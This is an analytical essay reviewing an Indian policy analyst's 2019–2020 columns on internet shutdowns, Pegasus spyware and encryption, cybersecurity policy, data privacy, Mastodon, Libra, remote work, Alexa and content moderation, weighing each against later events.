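Later events in Kashmir fit the theory better. In January 2020 the Supreme Court ruled against indefinite shutdowns. Officials then allowed slow 2G access to a list of approved sites, kept social media banned and renewed the restrictions every few days, according to the Internet Society's *Internet suspended in Jammu and Kashmir, India*. One would expect this if they feared a flood of posts, but their stated aims of preventing terrorism and stopping people from spreading provocative material would also explain the social media ban.

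The writer also argued that each shutdown makes the next one more likely, because officials eventually stop weighing the decision and cut access by reflex as the first step in curbing dissent. Human Rights Watch's *India 20 Internet Shutdowns 2017* (2017) counted 2 shutdowns in 2012 and 31 in 2016, and the column put the total for 2019 at more than 100. This rise does not prove that habit was the cause, since smartphone use and unrest might have increased too. Better evidence is that officials began using shutdowns for lesser problems. Rajasthan cut access before a teachers' examination and West Bengal before school examinations, as Radhika Jhalani points out in The Hindu's *Should Internet shutdowns be used to maintain public order?* (2023).

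The government defends internet shutdowns by arguing that rumours and calls to violence spread fast online. S. Jaishankar, the foreign minister, acknowledged to Politico that shutdowns were a problem, but said he saw no way to cut off only militants' communications. Police can at least counter rumours by milder means. During riots in Bengaluru in 2016, they used Twitter to correct false reports and answer questions.

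Internet shutdowns continued after the Supreme Court's ruling. Human Rights Watch and a partner organisation found that over the next three years, state governments often ordered them on vague and unsubstantiated grounds. New rules in 2024 limited each order to 15 days and required officials to publish it, but officials can issue another when it expires. In September 2025, officials suspended mobile internet in Leh, in the Himalayan territory of Ladakh, after deadly protests.

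### Pegasus and end-to-end encryption

Pegasus is spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. In 2019 its operators infected phones through WhatsApp calls, which worked even if the target did not answer. The Takshashila Institution column *How Pegasus works, strengths & weaknesses of E2E encryption* appeared after WhatsApp sued NSO on 29 October that year.

End-to-end encryption means that only the people in a conversation can read it. In simplified form, each phone has a public key that it shares and a private key that it keeps. The sender's phone locks the message with the recipient's public key, and only the recipient's private key can unlock it. The company's server passes on text that it cannot read. Guessing a key is hopeless if the key is long enough, because each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. A 128-bit key has 2⁷² (nearly five thousand billion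 billion) times as many possible values as a 56-bit key.

Pegasus reads messages after the phone has decrypted them, and can also record keystrokes and copy files. The column therefore correctly concluded that the spyware had defeated the device's security without breaking the encryption.

India was then considering rules that would make messaging services trace where a message came from. In support of the rules, the government could point to mobs that had organised lynchings on WhatsApp. The writer countered that activists, whistleblowers and diplomats depend on private communication, and wanted Indians protected from both foreign and domestic surveillance. Seth's signed column on the 2019 Bill also lists traceability among the ways the government was seeking more access.

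Spyware complicates the government's argument. OCCRP's *How Does Pegasus Work?* (2021) describes Pegasus as a response to the spread of encrypted messaging, which had left governments unable to listen in. A government with such spyware can read a suspect's messages without weakening encryption for everyone, but it can also use it against journalists and activists. India adopted a traceability rule in 2021 anyway, and WhatsApp challenged it in court. Human Rights Watch says the government has been unwilling to respond to allegations about the use of Pegasus.

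### The missing cybersecurity policy

The last unsigned piece, Takshashila Institution's *2020 cybersecurity policy has to enable global collaboration*, was about a policy the government planned for the following year. Seth, Waghre and Narain discussed the same subject in the podcast they recorded on 20 December, so any of them could have written the piece.

The column found three main faults in the existing 2013 policy. It had few measurable targets, set no clear standards for companies and did little for international cooperation. Its one firm number was a target of 500,000 cybersecurity professionals trained in five years. IBM estimated in 2018 that India had nearly 100,000 and needed about three million.

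Seth was less careful about the scale of the threat, describing breaches at a nuclear power plant and the space agency as two of the 1,852 attacks that hit India every minute. That rate would mean almost a billion attacks a year, most of them presumably automated attempts not comparable to a breach at a nuclear plant.

The column called it regrettable that India had not joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime or made an agreement under the CLOUD Act, an American law that lets approved countries request data directly from American companies. Approval depends partly on how well a country's own law protects privacy. The broad exemptions that Seth criticised in the 2019 Bill could therefore have made it harder for Indian police to get evidence from abroad.

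The prime minister promised in August 2020 that the new policy would come soon. Two years later the government had still not announced it, and Bhattacharjee (2022), in *India’s delayed cyber security policy*, called the 2013 version outdated and poorly implemented. Members of Parliament were asking about a replacement in December 2023 (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, *National Cyber Security Policy*, 2023). The government has since changed its formal rules on which ministries and agencies handle cybersecurity, which Bharadwaj (2025) examines in *Mapping India’s Cybersecurity Administration in 2025*. The new rules may improve coordination, but they do not set the measurable targets the column asked for.

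## Columns on technology companies and AI, 2019 to 2020

Seth objected when the government took data without consent, but he was more resigned about companies. In August 2019 he called the fight for online privacy a losing battle and advised people to get something in exchange for their data instead. His later columns on social media and working from home help explain why ordinary users would find it hard to negotiate such a trade.

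### Data as a bargaining chip

The author's note on ThePrint's *Privacy is dead* describes the writer only as a former University of Westminster scholar working as a project manager at Takshashila, but the podcast description names Seth. The note also suggests that he managed projects there before becoming a policy analyst.

The headline goes further than the column, in which Seth wrote that privacy was losing, not that it had already lost. He expected people who consider privacy an absolute right to disagree with him.

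Seth started from how large platforms make money. Facebook and Google record what people click on and how long they stay on a page to choose which advertisements to show them. Signing up is free, but users exchange information that helps advertisers sell them things for services such as search and photo storage. Seth thought people should see this as a transaction, and give up data only when they know what they will get for it.

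In his view, people got a worse deal when they gave their data to the government, which wanted it for law enforcement, national security and financial supervision and did not have to offer a service in exchange. He may have overstated this contrast, since states also collect data to run hospitals and pay benefits. His stronger point was that people often cannot refuse to give the state their data.

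He opened by saying, incorrectly, that Google had bought Nest, a maker of smart thermostats, "this year". Google bought Nest in 2014 and rebranded its own home devices under the Nest name in 2019.

The column's main weakness is that Seth did not explain how anyone would bargain. A user can accept a platform's terms or stay away, and one person's departure costs the company very little. Facebook's 2019 revenue was about $71 billion from some 2.5 billion monthly users, or less than $30 each, and much less for a typical user in Asia. Users would have more leverage if a union or trust negotiated for millions of them, but Seth did not propose one.

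### The case against joining Mastodon

In November 2019 many Indians were leaving Twitter, or threatening to, after it suspended the account of Sanjay Hegde, a Supreme Court lawyer. Critics also accused Twitter of blocking large numbers of tweets, particularly from accounts in Kashmir. Some of those leaving moved to Mastodon, a free social network that runs on many separate servers, each with its own moderators and rules.

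Seth admired Mastodon and wished Twitter had been built like it. No single company owns its users' data or sells their attention to advertisers. He still decided not to join, and gave his reasons in a signed column on the Takshashila Institution site:

- **Divided attention.** Social networks compete for people's time because more time means more advertising revenue. Someone who tries to leave Twitter may well drift back, and then has two habits to feed instead of one.
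- **Network effects.** A person's friends and favourite news outlets were on Twitter, so Mastodon was worth little to anyone whose contacts had not moved too.
- **Inertia.** New users had to learn about servers and "instances". There was no official Mastodon phone app, and reviewers complained that Tusky, the most popular substitute, was full of bugs.

The attention argument is the weakest of these when applied to Mastodon. Mastodon carries no advertising, so its developers have little reason to make it addictive. Seth's concern makes more sense as a general warning against adding another app to the ones people already check too often.

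Later events have supported his point about network effects. Mastodon grew to about 2.5 million monthly users in late 2022, after Elon Musk bought Twitter, but lost a large share of them within months. Meta's Threads signed up 100 million people in five days in 2023, largely because users could bring their Instagram accounts and contacts.

Seth exaggerated when he wrote that it would be nearly impossible to start or fund a new social media platform. TikTok already had more than 100 million users in India at the time. By showing people videos from strangers, it had avoided much of the difficulty of attracting users whose friends had not joined.

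In the column, Seth advised individual users, and his advice was sensible for any one of them. But if everyone follows it, they all stay on a platform that many of them dislike. Seth did not discuss remedies such as requiring large networks to exchange messages with smaller ones, which would let people leave without losing their contacts.

### Whether the bargain fits with consent

Seth's idea of a trade is compatible with consent in principle, because both require people to know what they are giving up and to be free to refuse. This is also why he could accept Google's use of data while objecting to a government that did not ask for consent.

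His own columns give reasons to doubt that users meet either condition in practice. Users cannot credibly threaten to take their data elsewhere if network effects and switching costs keep them on a platform. And if data brokers can resell a list to clients they cannot control, as he argued that December, people do not really know what they are agreeing to when they hand over their details.

*Privacy Is Not Dead, It Is Terminally Ill*, a Deccan Chronicle column from early 2020, describes the problem in more detail. The title sounds like a reply to the piece in ThePrint, but the column has no byline, so it is unclear whether Seth wrote it. The writer argued that consent had been a "placeholder" for most of the internet's history, because hardly anyone reads the terms and some apps collect data even after a user declines. Agreements also overlap, so someone who uses the automation service IFTTT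 to record Uber trips in a Google spreadsheet is subject to three companies' policies at once.

Seth hoped that phones would help by asking for permission when an app needs it. He credited Android 10 with introducing this, though Android had done so since 2015. Version 10 added the option to share location only while an app is open. Such prompts are clearer than a long contract, but Seth accepted that they could also make people more tired of being asked.

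The 2019 Bill would have left less room for such a trade than Seth did. It would have stopped companies from making a service conditional on consent to the use of data that was not needed to provide it. A search engine can find a web page without building an advertising profile of the person searching, so the rule might have prohibited the exchange Seth described, although companies would have replied that advertising pays for the search.

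In November 2023 Meta put an explicit price on the trade in Europe, offering users a choice between paying about €10 a month for Facebook without advertisements and accepting tracking. Although users knew the price, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025, on the grounds that they could not consent freely unless they were also offered a version that cost nothing and used less of their data.

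### The prediction about Libra

Facebook planned a digital currency, Libra, for cross-border payments and for people without bank accounts. An association in Switzerland was to issue it, backed by a basket of national currencies (Pistor, 2021).

Seth's column for OZY had appeared by about mid-September. It predicted that a lack of control would force countries to reject Libra, according to its link in the Takshashila Institution's podcast notes.

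*Libra and monetary sovereignty*, an essay on a Harvard blog, explains how Libra could weaken a government's control over prices. Facebook planned to base Libra on a basket of currencies that was half US dollars, with the rest in euros, yen, pounds and Singapore dollars. A central bank influences prices by changing the supply and cost of its own currency. If shops quoted prices in Libra, the bank could affect those prices only through its currency's share of the basket, and economic conditions in other countries would affect them too. India had particular reason to worry because the basket did not include the rupee.

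The forecast was not bold, since Maxine Waters, who chaired the US House Financial Services Committee, had called for a halt to Libra in June 2019, the month Facebook announced it. In September, France and Germany declared that "no private entity can claim monetary power" and planned to keep Libra out of Europe, according to The Stanford Daily's *Complexity Theory*.

Seth was right about the outcome. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal withdrew in October 2019. The following spring the association turned to coins each tied to one national currency, which answered part of the sovereignty objection, and in December 2020 it changed the name to Diem. By May 2021 Pistor was treating the project as a failure and a warning to other companies that might try to take over a basic power of the state. The association sold its assets to Silvergate, a California bank, in January 2022 and closed, saying that talks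 with American regulators had shown it could not go ahead.

His explanation also looks broadly correct. In 2025 the United States passed a law that lets licensed companies issue digital tokens backed by dollars. This suggests that its government would accept private digital money as long as it could supervise the issuer and the money stayed tied to the dollar.

### Zoom and working from home

Seth returned to the attention economy, the competition among online services for users' time, in a Deccan Herald column about Zoom, probably in late March 2020. India had just gone into lockdown, and many office workers were meeting by video.

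His argument depends on what he called friction, anything that makes a distraction slightly harder to reach. Technology companies try to remove it. Instagram's feed never ends, for example, and Netflix plays the next episode unless the viewer stops it. An office restores some friction, because scrolling through Instagram while a colleague is talking seems rude. At home nobody can see the phone, so this social deterrent mostly disappears.

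As a sign of the problem, Seth pointed to a Zoom feature that told hosts whether each participant had the meeting window active. Zoom removed it at the start of April after complaints about privacy. The feature also measured attention poorly, since someone taking notes in another window would have looked distracted.

The mechanism is plausible, but Seth offered no evidence of how much it affects work. Offices also have distractions. In a randomised experiment at the Chinese travel company Ctrip, published in 2015, call-centre staff who worked from home did 13% more work than those who stayed in the office, partly because they took fewer breaks and partly because home was quieter. But their employer could count their calls, so the result may not apply to people whose work is harder to measure.

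The rest of the column was about data. Seth expected that as more work moved online, video companies would have a stronger incentive to collect details such as a user's city, phone model and advertising identifier, and to share them with advertisers. He also expected a large increase in non-personal data, and wanted rules to govern it.

He put "most things discussed in office meetings" in this category. That is too broad, because a meeting recording contains people's faces, voices and opinions, and privacy law would normally cover much of it. It is also unclear what rules he wanted. Companies would want to keep their plans confidential, while the government was considering how to make them share non-personal data. Only two months earlier, Seth had criticised the 2019 Bill for letting the state demand such data.

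Seth thought the pandemic would speed up a shift to remote work that was already under way, but he declined to predict how much of the shift would last.

### Alexa, streaming and content moderation

Seth's other signed piece on technology companies from this period was a 2020 column for OZY. He argued that the company with the best bundle of services would win the streaming business, and that Disney should therefore buy Spotify that year, which it did not do.

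*Amazon, Fine Margins, and Ambient Computing*, an early 2020 piece about Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, appears on the Takshashila Institution's old site without an author's name. It discusses an event where Amazon launched 14 products, including earphones, glasses and a ring that people could talk to. The writer thought Amazon was trying to make talking to Alexa a habit by putting it everywhere, and was selling the devices so cheaply that the pricing might count as predatory.

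Seth guessed that users would eventually choose convenience and that AI would improve as the devices supplied more training data, though privacy would probably suffer. He worried specifically that devices with several voice assistants would listen for several trigger words and so make more accidental recordings.

The privacy forecast was sound. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US charges that it had kept children's voice recordings for too long. In March 2025 it removed a setting that let some users keep their recordings on the device, as it introduced a version of Alexa built on generative AI. Amazon's commercial strategy worked less well. Its devices business reportedly lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, and the company soon abandoned the ring.

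The second subject is content moderation, the work of finding and removing harmful posts. *Why India needs to be the centre for content moderation reform*, in Deccan Chronicle, opens with the $52 million that Facebook agreed in May 2020 to pay American moderators whose work had damaged their mental health. Seth thought this sum understated the cost of keeping platforms clean, and hoped that the lessons would prevent similar harm to others.

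Another column in the Deccan Chronicle, apparently from September 2020, opposed a proposal for one set of moderation rules for every platform in India, on the grounds that platforms differ too much. Seth's authorship of this column is also unconfirmed.

### Artificial intelligence

Seth does not seem to have published a column or given an interview on AI regulation, ethics or risk. The closest he came was hosting the 2022 podcast on China's rules for algorithms, where he asked the questions. Takshashila published a paper on AI governance in 2023, but other people wrote it, so it is not evidence of his views.

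His signed columns mention AI only in passing. In ThePrint he wrote that AI and internet-connected devices would make arguments about data matter more, because both depend on data. The 2018 working paper on AI and cross-border data flows started from the same idea.

India's debate about AI has since moved on to other questions. In November 2025, a government-appointed committee produced national AI governance guidelines, which Hindustan Times' *Light touch AI regulation path* (2025) praised for balancing safety with innovation. By August 2026, Jain and Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, were calling for a comprehensive AI law focused on protecting workers and making India less vulnerable to foreign decisions, such as American restrictions on advanced models.
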